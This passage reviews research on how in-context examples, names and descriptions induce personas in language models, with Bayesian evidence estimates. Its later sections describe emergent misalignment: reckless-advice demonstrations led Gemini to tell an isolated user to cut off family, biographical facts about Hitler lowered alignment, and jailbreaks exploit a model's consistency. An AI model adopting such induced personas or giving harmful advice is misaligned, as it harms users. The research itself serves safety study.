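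Forgetting, which Gupta and colleagues measured with coin tosses, could also contribute. Forgetting at a constant rate limits the total evidence, whereas γN^(1−α) keeps growing as the prompt gets longer. Slow enough forgetting might be hard to tell apart from a power law within 128 shots. Their predictions would differ for a prompt of several thousand shots, where a persona with a very low prior would eventually take over under the power law but might never do so under constant-rate forgetting.

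Averaging alone could produce some of the effect. Suppose half the sequences of shots flip the model abruptly at 10 shots and the other half at 40. The average probability would then stay at one half between 10 and 40 shots, although no single conversation changed gradually. A formula fitted to that average would represent the differences between sequences as a slow accumulation of evidence. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their formula fits averages better than individual results. For a single prompt, N* is best read as a typical value.

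### Copying without a persona

The curve could rise even if the model has not inferred a persona. Transformers contain induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came after it. In the questionnaire, a similar mechanism could find the earlier statement most like the new one and repeat its answer, without inferring who was speaking. Copying would work better with longer prompts because they are more likely to contain a close match.

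Kowalyshyn and colleagues tried to separate inference from copying in a task with no persona. They placed 16 nouns on a map, either a four-by-four grid or a ring, and generated text by moving at random from each word to one of its neighbours. Llama-3.1-8B, this time without post-training, predicted the next word. A copying mechanism uses only pairs of words that have already appeared together, while a model that infers the map should also favour neighbours that have not yet appeared as a pair.

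Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that inference and copying operate together. When a prompt mixed text from the grid and ring maps equally, the model's activations contained both layouts at once, in separate directions. Copying alone would more plausibly have produced a single blend. The researchers also inserted activations from a grid prompt into a ring prompt. In the later layers, this raised the probability of grid neighbours, including pairs that had never appeared in the ring prompt. Steering along the average difference between the two maps recovered 45% of the gap in the model's preferences, but had much less effect on the unseen pairs.

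They also propose that a model's prior depends on complexity. The grid has 24 connections and takes 96 bits to describe, while the ring has 16 and takes 64 bits. The fitted b was lower for the grid, as the proposal predicts. But comparing only two maps can't show why the grid had the lower prior. The cause could be the longer description, the larger number of neighbours to choose from, or another difference between the maps. The experiment also can't settle whether a complicated character has a lower prior than a simple one and therefore needs more examples.

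No one has measured how much of the curve for the questionnaire comes from copying. A better test would use questions whose answers don't appear in the examples.

### Larger models and biographical facts

Berczi, Kim and colleagues ran a similar test on larger models in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*. They filled the prompt with harmless biographical questions and first-person answers that fit Adolf Hitler, such as having been born in Austria near the German border. No single fact identified him. They then asked the model for its name, year of birth and other personal details, collecting 100 replies for each number of facts in the prompt.

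The share of in-character replies from Llama 3.3 70B followed the same kind of S-shaped curve, and Berczi and colleagues report that the formula fit it well. About half the replies were in character after six facts, and nearly all were after 15. Judging by the example they give, each fact takes about 25 tokens including the chat markers, so six facts take about 150 tokens and 15 take about 375. The estimate of six is approximate because, with 100 replies per point, the margin of error near one half is about ten percentage points.

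The few shots that Llama-3.1-70B needed on the questionnaire also come to roughly 100 to 200 tokens, so two different kinds of evidence give similar counts for models of the same size and family. The 8-billion-parameter model often needed more. Size may help because a larger model predicts more precisely how each character would answer, which would raise γ. Other differences between the models, such as their post-training, could also explain the gap.

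Model size doesn't reliably predict resistance across developers. Berczi and colleagues found that Qwen3-Next, with 80 billion parameters, needed more facts than Llama, and that OpenAI's GPT-OSS, with 120 billion, was the most resistant of the three. The order can also change with the persona. GPT-4.1 was harder to turn into Hitler than Llama was, and levelled off at about 90%. But with examples set in 1984, when the Terminator of the films is a killer, GPT-4.1 gave the killer's replies 44% of the time after one example, while Llama reached only about 30% after 32. The number of examples needed therefore applies only to a particular model and persona, and testing a single persona can't show that one model is more resistant than another in general.

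The number of examples needed depends heavily on how famous the persona is. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used the same method with Llama 3.3 70B and 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon. They asked the model five questions about its identity, five times each, and had another model judge whether the replies were in character. The token counts below again assume 25 tokens per fact.

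| Facts in the prompt | Tokens (approximate) | Replies in character, average of 15 personas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 100 | 0.3% |
| 6 | 150 | 10% |
| 10 | 250 | 25% |
| 15 | 375 | 37% |
| 20 | 500 | 47% |
| 32 | 800 | 50% |

At 32 facts, the better-known figures reached 80–100% and the obscure ones stayed at zero, so the 50% average describes hardly any of them and doesn't mark a transition point. Five of the 15 personas were types without a famous name, such as a chronicler in ancient Athens, which may account for some of the zeros. At six facts the average was 10%, compared with about half for Hitler on the same model.

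The formula can explain this through γ. If a model has learned little about a person, that person's biography doesn't make the facts in the prompt much more probable than any other biography would, so each fact adds little evidence. In the invented example with b = −6, making each shot ten times weaker raises N* from 20 to about 920. A persona can therefore require too many examples to be practical even if its prior isn't especially low.

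The position of the examples matters as well. A reader of the post by Berczi and colleagues tried to reproduce the result by putting all the questions and answers into one user message. After 15 facts, Llama 3.3 70B wrote about their subject in the third person and said that someone seemed to be assembling a profile. The same text in the assistant's own turns would have been evidence about the assistant. The researchers replied that they had seen similar behaviour and that models often infer that the user wants them to take on a character. They describe personas brought in by examples as largely role-play. If so, part of the evidence that accumulates over the shots is about what the user wants, and it has to overcome the model's prior against reading the prompt as a request for imitation.

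A persona seems to take many examples largely because it starts out unlikely and each example is weak evidence for it, since models can pick out a simple task from far fewer. Yan and colleagues gave 12 models examples of one of five word tasks, such as turning singular nouns into plurals, and tried to identify the task from the hidden state. After one example they did about as well as guessing, but after four they were right at least 97% of the time in every model. A pair such as "cat" and "cats" fits few other tasks, and nothing in a model's training counts against plurals, whereas a psychopath's "No" fits many other characters and post-training has made the psychopath unlikely.

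The published counts probably lean towards personas that are easy to induce. Bigelow and colleagues chose datasets on which they expected a model to approach 100% within 128 shots, because they needed to see the whole curve. Berczi and colleagues also tried examples with no well-known character behind them, including German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, and saw essentially no change of persona with up to 90 examples. The questionnaire counts come from forced choices between "Yes" and "No", and a model that gives a psychopath's answer to the next statement might not write a whole page in that character. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, so the counts for the latest assistants could be quite different.

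## When can one sentence replace a hundred examples?

The counts in the previous section come from prompts made of examples, from which the model must infer an unnamed character. Naming the character usually takes far less text. "You are a pirate" is about four tokens, and it gets most assistants to answer the next question in a pirate's voice.

The log-odds sum can account for the difference. If the odds are 22,000 to 1 against the next speaker being a beekeeper, a prompt has to supply 10 nats to make the beekeeper as likely as not. A heading such as "A beekeeper wrote the following answers" could do this alone. If it appears above one in 1,000 sets of answers by beekeepers and one in 22 million sets by other people, it is rare in both groups but 22,000 times as common among beekeepers, which adds 10 nats. The prompt could instead supply the answers themselves. If 84% of beekeepers and 76%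 of other people agree with "I like being outdoors", a "Yes" adds ln(0.84/0.76), or 0.1 nats, so the prompt needs a hundred independent answers of this kind.

| Prompt | Nats per item | Items | Total nats | Tokens (approximate) | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | 10 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.25 |
| Yes/no answers | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 2,200 | 0.005 |

The gap is wider in practice because the answers overlap. With the previous section's invented numbers, a phrase worth 6 nats would lower the transition point N* from 63 shots to 20.

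A heading can provide this much evidence because bylines, interview introductions and play scripts nearly always match the text that follows them. Post-training strengthens the link by rewarding models for following instructions. A name only has to identify the character, because the model's weights supply the details. Choosing one of a million equally likely characters therefore takes ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, however complicated the character is. But a name is of little use if the model knows nothing about the character.

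Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, score an instruction by the log of the ratio of its probability under a rival task to its probability under the intended one. In their theory, an instruction copied next to every example counts as evidence only once, because the writer chose it once. New examples add evidence, and so do paraphrases if each is a separate draw from the ways people describe the task. Ten paraphrases by one prompt writer probably aren't separate draws, since they all reflect the same choice of persona.

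### What a description is worth in examples

Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, measure the value of a description as the number of extra examples that would reduce a predictor's error by the same amount. In their main problem, each output is a weighted sum of five inputs plus random noise, and the task is to work out the weights. A description gives an estimate of the weights with precision c, the inverse of the estimate's variance. For an ideal reader that knows little about the weights beforehand, the description is worth about c + d + 1 examples, where d is the number of weights. A description that is accurate to within about a tenth of the noise has c = 100 and replaces about 106 examples.

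That value falls sharply if the description might be about the wrong task. If the chance of that is 10%, the same description is worth only 4.7 examples on its own. Precision makes little difference, since a description a hundred times less precise is worth 4.1. But if the prompt also contains 100 examples, the doubtful description is worth another 83.5 examples, because the ones in the prompt show whether it applies.

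The cap is low partly because squared error heavily penalises the occasional large miss. A persona sentence that the model treats as 90% reliable would be enough to make the persona more likely than not. Adding detail to the sentence could not raise the probability above 90%, but adding examples could.

Nguyen and colleagues also consider a description that covers only part of the task, as most persona descriptions do. "A retired teacher who loves trains" doesn't specify the person's temper or politics. In their problem, a precise description of three of the five weights is worth 3.2 examples on its own and 44 once the prompt contains 100 examples. Its value rises because the examples fill in what the description leaves out, and its precision then starts to matter.

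How much a network relies on a description depends on its training. In one experiment, small transformers learned from data in which one description in ten was wrong. When tested with descriptions that were always right, they still gave the descriptions less than full weight and gained only 60% of the available benefit.

The researchers asked six large language models to predict numbers scattered around an unknown average, and added a sentence giving an estimate of the average and its margin of error. For an ideal reader, the most precise version of that sentence was as informative as 34.6 examples. Without step-by-step reasoning, no model got a third of that benefit. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B got all of it. This suggests that a model can understand a sentence and still give it too little weight, although weighing two numerical estimates requires arithmetic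 that adopting a persona does not.

### Naming, describing and demonstrating

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison for personas in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*. They had four models play 75 well-known people and fictional characters, such as Sheldon Cooper, using five kinds of prompt. Each model filled in a personality questionnaire in character, then chose what to do in 30 situations and wrote free answers to 18 questions. The researchers correlated the questionnaire with the behaviour across six traits.

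| What the prompt contained | Correlation between questionnaire and behaviour |
|---|---|
| Name and a list of traits | 0.92 |
| Name only | 0.85 |
| Encyclopedia text without the name | 0.81 |
| Description that another model wrote from the character's dialogue | 0.81 |
| The dialogue itself | 0.74 |

A prompt containing only the character's name scored higher than one with pages of dialogue. However, an assistant that ignored the prompt and kept its usual persona could also have scored well, because the correlation only measures how consistent the model is. The researchers also compared the models' behaviour with trait ratings from fans of the characters, which is a more informative test, and the five prompts ranked in the same order.

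The description beat the dialogue even though GPT-5.5 wrote it from that dialogue. An ideal reader of the dialogue would gain nothing from such a summary. Either the models are poor at inferring a persona from dialogue, or GPT-5.5 recognised some of the characters and added details that weren't in the dialogue.

Naming a trait also works better than demonstrating it. *BIG5-CHAT* (2024) gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct either an instruction to show a high or low level of a trait, or ten sample replies from speakers with that level. The model then answered a 120-question personality test scored from 1 to 5. Its average score was 3.5 with neither prompt. Instructions moved it to 4.9 for high levels and 1.4 for low ones, while examples moved it to 3.7 and 2.3. On a shorter test, examples of high openness lowered the model's openness score from 4.4 to 4.0, perhaps because the model already rates itself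 as more open than the speakers in the examples seemed. The comparison gives instructions an advantage, since they name the trait that the test measures.

Wording can also set the strength of a trait. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) describes prompts for nine levels of each trait, from "extremely low" to "extremely high". Median scores were just above 1.1 at the lowest level and between 4.2 and 4.8 at the highest. Showing the difference between "very" and "extremely" would probably take many examples, because speakers at those two levels would mostly give the same answers.

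A good description can make a character's name almost unnecessary. In *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, Peng and Chen (2026) replaced the name with a placeholder but kept the rest of the profile. On a five-point scale for staying true to the character, GPT-4o fell from 2.88 to 2.79, Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 3.25 to 3.23, and Llama-3.1-405B stayed at 2.91. Peng and Chen emphasise the decline, but its small size is just as notable. One reason may be that many of the profiles still identify the character, as a mention of friends called Ron and Hermione would identify Harry Potter.

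Examples are hard to replace when no short label exists for a style. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tests whether models can imitate ordinary people's writing. When GPT-4o imitated a person's emails without seeing any samples, authorship classifiers included that person in their top five guesses 29% of the time. With five samples, this rose to 60%. For news articles, samples raised the rate only from 84% to 87%, possibly because an article's subject already points to the journalist. The model has probably never learned to associate an office worker's name with a writing style, and few people could describe their own style well enough for a model to copy it.

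### Searching for the most effective prompt

If prompts differ this much in efficiency, a search could look for the best one of a given length. Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, do this for small transformers trained on simple random sources. They start with a score for the text that follows the prompt, such as 1 if it is a balanced string of brackets and 0 otherwise. The aim is to find the prompt z with the highest average score, J(z). For an ideal reader,

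J(z) = Σ (posterior probability of source k after z) × (average score of text from source k after z),

with an integral in place of the sum if the sources form a continuous range. A good prompt therefore moves the posterior towards sources that tend to produce high-scoring text.

Their method, Posterior Prefix Tuning, first has the transformer generate 5,000 long sequences from an empty prompt. Each sequence reveals one source that the transformer considers possible, so together they approximate its prior. The method then optimizes a recipe for producing prompts, instead of testing prompts one by one. For coin tosses, the recipe is just a probability of heads, α. A coin with bias p would produce a random prompt of m tosses from this recipe with an average probability of

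W = [αp + (1 − α)(1 − p)]^m.

Weighting the sampled coins by W approximates the posterior. The method adjusts α to raise the weighted average score, then rounds the result to an actual prompt. It doesn't run the transformer again during the search, and it can reuse the same 5,000 samples for any number of scores.

The researchers tested prompts of 6 and 50 tokens, with two possible tokens and four-token continuations. They compared their method with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a standard search that uses gradients to change individual tokens. With 6 tokens there are only 64 prompts, so they could check every one. For coin tosses, both methods found the best prompt or came close to it. For a source in which each token depends on the one before, a low-noise version of the new method found the best prompt for producing balanced brackets in all ten runs. At 50 tokens the order reversed on that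 task, and the older search produced balanced brackets 61% of the time, compared with about 2% for the new method. The new method did better at both lengths when the goal was to imitate a particular source.

The aim is similar to finding a reset word, since both searches look for an input that controls a hidden state. But a reset word has to work from every starting state, while Baker and colleagues assume that nothing comes before the prompt. Earlier input can make a large difference even when predicting coin tosses. Under the prior they use for coin tosses, an ideal reader that has seen h heads and t tails gives the next toss a probability of (h + ½)/(h + t + 1) of being heads. Four heads are enough to raise this to 90% if there were no earlier tosses, but after ten tails it takes 94.

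A closer counterpart would be a search for the prompt that works best after the least favourable earlier conversation, with a limit on that conversation's length or evidence. The limit is necessary because a Bayesian reader has no reset word. Nobody appears to have run such a search for personas. Posterior Prefix Tuning is probably the nearest published method in theory because it targets the posterior directly, but it needs a family of sources described by a few numbers. The researchers note that real language models fit the underlying theory loosely at best.

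Searches on full-sized models are more practical but have no such theory behind them. *Profile-LLM* (2025) gives a language model earlier personality prompts with their scores and has it write a new one that should score higher, without naming the trait. *IROTE* (2025) searches for short written self-reflections that bring out a trait, and compares this with choosing the most informative examples. To choose those examples, researchers train a copy of the model on statements that fit the persona, then pick the statements whose log-probability is much higher under the copy than under the original. This difference estimates how many nats of evidence each example provides, so the method selects directly for evidence.

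### Reporting a persona and acting on it

A sentence can tell a model exactly which persona the user wants without making the model act on it. A model asked to be a human pen pal might write warm, chatty letters but still decline to claim it is human, even though it understands that part of the request. If asked to be a critic who hates every book, it might adopt the style but not the values, and write cutting sentences around a fair verdict.

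The persona the user asks for and the persona the assistant enacts are separate latent variables. A clear instruction may settle the first with 10 nats of evidence. But if a model that fully understands the request acts like the harsh critic in only 60% of its replies, a clearer instruction supplying 20 nats can't raise that figure. This limit is the same kind as the cap for doubtful descriptions, but examples in the assistant's own turns may get past it because they are evidence about how the assistant behaves.

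Questionnaires can miss this gap. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models prompts describing an agreeable persona, then tried to predict from each model's output whether the persona was in the prompt. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness added between 3.6 and 4.4 to the log-odds that the persona was in the prompt. The researchers also expected an agreeable persona to make models change their answers to moral dilemmas more often after a user disagreed. The same increase in this behaviour changed the log-odds by between −0.05 and 0.32, depending on the wording of the persona prompt. A persona with strong self-control likewise changed models' self-reports but not how many risks they took in a card game.

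The test may have been too demanding, because broad traits predict specific actions weakly in people too. In a follow-up, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about the specific behaviour instead, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in the game. On three of the four tasks, stated intentions correlated with behaviour in the same conversation at 0.40 on average, about as strongly as in people. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation disappeared in nine of the models. Detailed personas made the models' self-reports more consistent between conversations but did not restore the correlation in any of the nine. The difference between same and separate conversations suggests that a model's stated intentions partly guide its behaviour by being in the context, where they act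 as evidence about the assistant. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that safety training may separate what models say from what they do, but they did not test this.

Newer models do much better when a trait has definite consequences. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPersonaBench*, put a trait such as "diet: vegan" into a profile with hundreds of other details, then gave the model an everyday task that did not mention the trait. The vegan's task was to choose a meal in a survey, a chat, a restaurant website and a desktop app, and the model failed if it ordered any meat. Across 2,460 tasks covering 867 traits, Gemini 3.8 Flash acted in character in 84.7%, Claude Opus 5.5 in 82.9% and GPT-6 Astra in 82.1%. So a few tokens were enough to change what the models did, even among many distracting details.

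The share of scenarios that a model passed in all four settings was lower, at 37.9–64.3%. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign of fragility, but some drop is inevitable. A model with an independent 85% chance of passing in each setting would pass all four only 52% of the time.

Better models may explain the difference from the earlier results, but the choice of traits probably matters too. A vegan will almost never order beef, whereas an agreeable person is only slightly more likely than others to give way on a moral dilemma. A model could therefore play the agreeable persona perfectly and show almost no change on that test. Some descriptions are even less predictive of behaviour. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that details about real participants in psychology experiments, such as their age, barely improved models' predictions of what those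 people did, with a standardized effect between −0.02 and 0.02.

A fairer test uses moments when the persona and the model's own habits call for different actions. *ANIMASK* (2026) reports such a test with characters in simulated stories. In one story, a character called Sela confronts people directly, while the same model without her description waits or approaches cautiously. Persona and habit disagreed at about one decision point in four. At the rest, a model that ignored the persona would have looked just as faithful to it. When they disagreed, five of the six models followed the persona 54–68% of the time, and Gemini followed it 36% of the time. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers excluded characters whose persona had no clear effect.

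## Do examples of one habit bring in a whole character?

A profile that lists "diet: vegan" names the intended trait, but when given examples, the model has to infer what they have in common. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro a few questions about money or extreme sports, each with a reckless answer, and then changed the subject. The model advised a user who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off all contact with friends and family back home.

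A character is a set of traits that tend to occur together, so a model that infers a character from one habit should also change in ways the examples didn't show. If examples of reckless financial advice changed only the model's financial answers, the model would have learned a task rather than a persona, much as it learns to form plurals from a few pairs of nouns.

### What one habit implies about others

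Suppose an ideal reader considers three possible speakers: a helpful assistant, someone who is reckless about everything, and someone who is reckless only about money. Either reckless speaker is ten times as likely as the assistant to give each reckless financial answer. This figure is invented for the example.

| Reckless financial answers | Assistant | Reckless about everything | Reckless only about money |
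|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 9.1% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 47.3% | 47.9% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 0.9% | 90.1% | 9.0% |
| 8 | <0.001% | 90.9% | 9.1% |

The generally reckless speaker remains ten times as likely as the one who is reckless only about money, because both would give the same financial answers. Adding financial examples can't settle whether the recklessness is general. That depends on the prior, which reflects how often financial recklessness occurs with other kinds in the training text. A single piece of sensible medical advice would be far more informative. If the speaker who is reckless only about money is 20 times as likely to give it, that speaker becomes twice as likely as the other.

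Berczi and colleagues make a similar argument about their biographical facts. A famous person accounts for many different answers, whereas a narrow rule such as "answer this one question differently" can't account for more than one. This would also explain why their lists of German cities and bird names didn't bring in a character, since no well-known character is associated with them.

### The persona selection model

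Marks and colleagues at Anthropic apply this reasoning to training. In their persona selection model, post-training refines one of the characters learned in pretraining, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves. To predict the effect of a training example, they recommend asking what sort of character would give that reply to that prompt. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

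Their main evidence is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour changes its answers to unrelated questions. For example, models trained to write insecure code have expressed a desire to harm humans. A programmer who plants security holes is more likely than most to be malicious, so the code is evidence of malice. When the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the same code no longer produces the broad misalignment. Writing insecure code on request is only evidence of following instructions.

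In another case, training on archaic bird names led a model to say that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. The bird names that Berczi and colleagues put in the context had no such effect, so training and context don't always produce the same behavior.

Marks and colleagues nevertheless expect training on examples and reading them in context to work in similar ways. They cite research that found directions in a model's activations for traits such as "evil" and "sycophancy". Training data, system prompts and examples in the context can all move a model along these directions, which suggests that training on an example resembles reading it as evidence. They think the strict version of this view, that a trained model is still purely a text predictor, is too strong. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message about a coin flip that would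 decide which of two tasks the model received. In 88% of cases it continued with the side that led to the task it preferred, and in 1% with the other side. Across many variants of the test, the model before post-training gave each side a probability of about 50%.

The paper also discusses rival views about what lies behind the Assistant. One compares the model to a shoggoth, an alien creature with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. Another, at the opposite extreme, compares it to an operating system with no goals beyond those of the characters it runs. Between these extremes, post-training might create a simple router that switches between characters, for instance to keep users engaged. The Assistant could also be a role played by another human-like character, or a figure in a story whose plot will eventually corrupt it. Marks and colleagues don't think current evidence settles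 which view is right. Showing that examples of one habit bring out others wouldn't settle it either, because an actor or a router could produce the same replies as a model that had inferred a new character.

### Reckless advice in one field

Afonin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* that examples in the context can cause emergent misalignment without any training. According to Liu and colleagues, Afonin and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that instructions to prioritise the context strengthened the effect. This explanation doesn't require the model to infer a character.

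Liu and colleagues tested the effect with more controls. For each of two subjects, risky finance and extreme sports, they drew ten sets of eight reckless answers. They presented each set either as demonstrations, with a blank response at the end, or as excerpts from documents, then asked 64 questions. Another model scored the replies, and a reply counted as misaligned if it was coherent and scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. The researchers also separately analysed 35 of the questions, excluding any close to money, physical risk, medicine, crime or vulnerable people.

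| Examples | Questions | Misaligned after demonstrations | Misaligned after documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | All 64 | 30.6% | 0.6% |
| Finance | 35 unrelated | 28.6% | 1.1% |
| Sports | All 64 | 32.3% | 0.8% |
| Sports | 35 unrelated | 31.4% | 1.4% |

The rate of misaligned answers hardly falls on unrelated questions, so the model did not learn a habit limited to money or sport. Demonstrations of common false beliefs, which are not harmful in themselves, also led to misaligned answers about 16% of the time. Most replies after any of these demonstrations were still acceptable, but the misaligned rate rose to between 53% and 68% on a different set of questions written to bring out character traits.

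Two examples were enough in a smaller test with one set of financial examples, where the rate was 41% after two examples, 40% after eight and 8% after 64. Each answer was about 33 words long, so two examples with their questions come to perhaps 150 tokens. The early plateau fits the pattern in the invented table, but the later fall does not. Liu and colleagues report that refusals increased in longer prompts, but caution that a single set of examples can't show whether the number of examples caused the fall. A long run of reckless answers may also be evidence that someone is trying to manipulate the model.

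Many models showed little or no effect. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 11% of the time after the financial examples, and Kimi K2.5 less than 2%. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave none. But these models gave only 32 replies per condition, and a true rate of 9% would produce no misaligned answers about one time in 20. Smaller open models from Qwen and Mistral mostly refused or became incoherent, and showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples.

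### Character, format or consistency

Two simpler explanations could account for some of this spread. The model might be continuing the pattern of a list in which questions get reckless answers. Or it might be keeping its replies consistent with what it appears to have said already. Marks and colleagues note that when a model begins a reply by agreeing to help with a harmful request, it tends to go on helping, and many jailbreaks exploit this.

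Liu and colleagues presented the same eight financial answers to Gemini in several ways, which helps to separate these explanations.

| Presentation of the answers | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue in the same style | 52.3% |
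| Documents | 0% |
| Documents, with a request to continue in the same style | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout can't be the whole explanation, because it has no effect when it is labelled as something not to imitate. The model's tendency to stay consistent with its own replies can't be the whole explanation either, because documents are not its replies, yet they had the largest effect once the researchers asked the model to continue in the documents' style. The same request had no effect when the documents contained sensible advice.

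In another experiment, the reckless answers appeared in real earlier turns of a chat, either as the assistant's replies or as the output of a software tool. Without a request to continue, at most 4.8% of replies were misaligned. This result fits poorly with the simple Bayesian account, in which the assistant's own turns should be the best evidence about the assistant. The next table shows the rates with the request.

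| Model | Examples | Answers came from the assistant | Answers came from a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Finance | 52.4% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Sports | 45.7% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1 | Finance | 35.2% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | Sports | 19.0% | 1.9% |

For Gemini, it made little difference who had given the answers, which is evidence against the explanation that it was under pressure to stay consistent with its own earlier answers. Grok was affected almost only by the assistant's own answers. Pressure to stay consistent could explain this, but Grok could also have been inferring the assistant's character from the answers, since a tool's output is weak evidence of what the assistant is like.

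The rates measured with a request are weak evidence that a character spreads on its own. The request was to preserve the pattern, style, attitude and decision rule of the earlier answers, so a model that simply followed instructions would generalise them too. Demonstrations without a request are better evidence, but they can't show whether the model has adopted a reckless character or a broad rule such as "give reckless advice about everything". Liu and colleagues also looked for an internal cause in a small open model. They found a direction in its activations that tracked the combination of harmful content and a request to continue, but steering along it did not make the model misaligned.

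Earlier replies can still influence later ones, though. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that Llama-3.1 sometimes answered the same question differently depending on the conversation before it, and generally more often when that conversation had kept to one topic. Because the effect is generally stronger within a topic, it is a poor explanation for spread from finance to philosophy.

### Traits carried by nonsense

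A character could also spread through answers unrelated to it. Feng and Radmard (2025), in *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, tested this with questions such as "Would teaspoons whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami?" In a first conversation, they prompted a model either to behave well or to give bad advice in one field, such as medicine. After the model answered some questions in that field, they asked it the nonsense questions and recorded the log-odds of "Yes" and "No". They kept the questions that best distinguished the two prompts and paired each with the answer that was relatively more likely under one of the prompts.

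They then placed only these questions and answers in a new conversation and tested the model on safety questions. They measured how much probability the model gave to prewritten good and bad answers, compared with its probabilities after the same nonsense questions with random answers. In most cases, answers from the badly behaved model made bad advice more probable. For Mistral Small 24B, this happened in every field, including fields the original prompt had not mentioned. For Llama 3.1 8B, only answers collected after medical advice reliably affected all the fields.

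The format was the same in every condition, and the new conversation contained no earlier advice for the model to stay consistent with. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* therefore attributes the effect to the model inferring a persona and then keeping it up. But if the badly behaved model said "Yes" more often, a run of "Yes" answers might also contribute by making the model more compliant in general. A comparison with random answers wouldn't rule this out.

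Consistency alone has a hard time explaining one result. When the researchers removed the persona prompt before asking the nonsense questions, but left Mistral's dangerous advice in the conversation, the answers had the opposite effect, making later advice safer. Radmard suggests the model had become defensive after seeing dangerous advice with no explanation for it. The experiment shows a few bits of unrelated text can carry information about a persona, but the researchers had to select the most informative questions to detect it. Ordinary conversation would probably carry much less per answer.

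### From biography to values

The clearest evidence that a model can infer a character comes from Berczi and colleagues' experiment with facts about Hitler. The facts covered harmless matters such as his favourite music and daily habits, so neither a rule about giving bad advice nor consistency with earlier replies would predict bad answers about ethics. Yet Llama 3.3 70B's average alignment score on 38 other questions fell from about 91 to 74 out of 100. Hitler, whom the model learned about in training, is the link between the music and the ethics.

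The model can also keep two characters apart. Berczi and colleagues mixed the Hitler facts with an equal number of ordinary AI answers and put tags around only the Hitler facts. Nearly all the replies were in character when the next question had tags, and the model stayed closer to the usual assistant when it didn't. Moving the tags to the AI's answers reversed the pattern. An ideal reader would do the same if it considered that the tags might mark a change of speaker.

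Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether a model that takes on such a character also takes on the character's beliefs. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to separate true statements from false ones. They then used it to compare false statements that a historical figure would have believed with false statements that the figure would have rejected. With 32 biographical facts in the context, the probe scored the first kind as less false than the second. The gap was about half as large as with a detailed system prompt (0.46 against 0.86). Neutral facts, or facts shuffled from other people's lives, did not reproduce it. The biography therefore brought in some of the person's worldview, but they conclude that the model's own representation of what is true changed little.

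Examples seem to bring in a character's values less readily than its name. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *Personascope* (2026), tested characters such as Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, on 30 kinds of question. After reading examples, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Voldemort but refused to advise on silencing journalists. It gave the advice when a system prompt named the character. None of their set-ups produced a large change in harmful behaviour unless the model also adopted the identity. But they mostly tested named characters, and Liu and colleagues' reckless examples changed Gemini's advice without giving it a new name.

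The wording of the questions affected some of these results. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to be Voldemort made excuses for the character's impossible knowledge 94% of the time when asked leading questions and 55% of the time when asked open ones.

### Training and context compared

If training and context select from the same set of characters, they should act on the same internal features. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found a small set of directions present in a model before any harmful training. Removing these directions from the activations during that training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the model without the harmful training produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of replies.

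Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that training does not install a general evil character. They measured how far each test question was from the harmful training data in the original model's activations. The trained model's answers tended to be less evil when the question was further away (average correlation −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data). Rewriting the training data in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by about half. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) likewise found that the effects of such training can depend on features as superficial as the length of the replies. A character should not be so sensitive to distance and format, although people also show some traits only in certain settings.

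Li and colleagues then put eight examples of evil answers in the context of untrained models. This time, distance and evil had an average correlation of +0.43, which they take as a sign that prompting changes a model's persona in a way that training does not. But the correlation may have another explanation, because they measured distance from a set of insecure code, while the eight examples answered open-ended questions. If models gave evil answers only to questions like those in the examples, those questions would probably be far from the code, and the correlation would be positive too. Measuring distance from the eight examples would be a fairer test.

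Sturgeon and colleagues found that training Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures moved the false beliefs of the figures' era only 0.05 of the way from false to true on the probe's scale. Training that caused emergent misalignment moved falsehoods about historical evils by 0.28. Both changes came from training, so the method of changing the model can't fully explain how deep the change goes.

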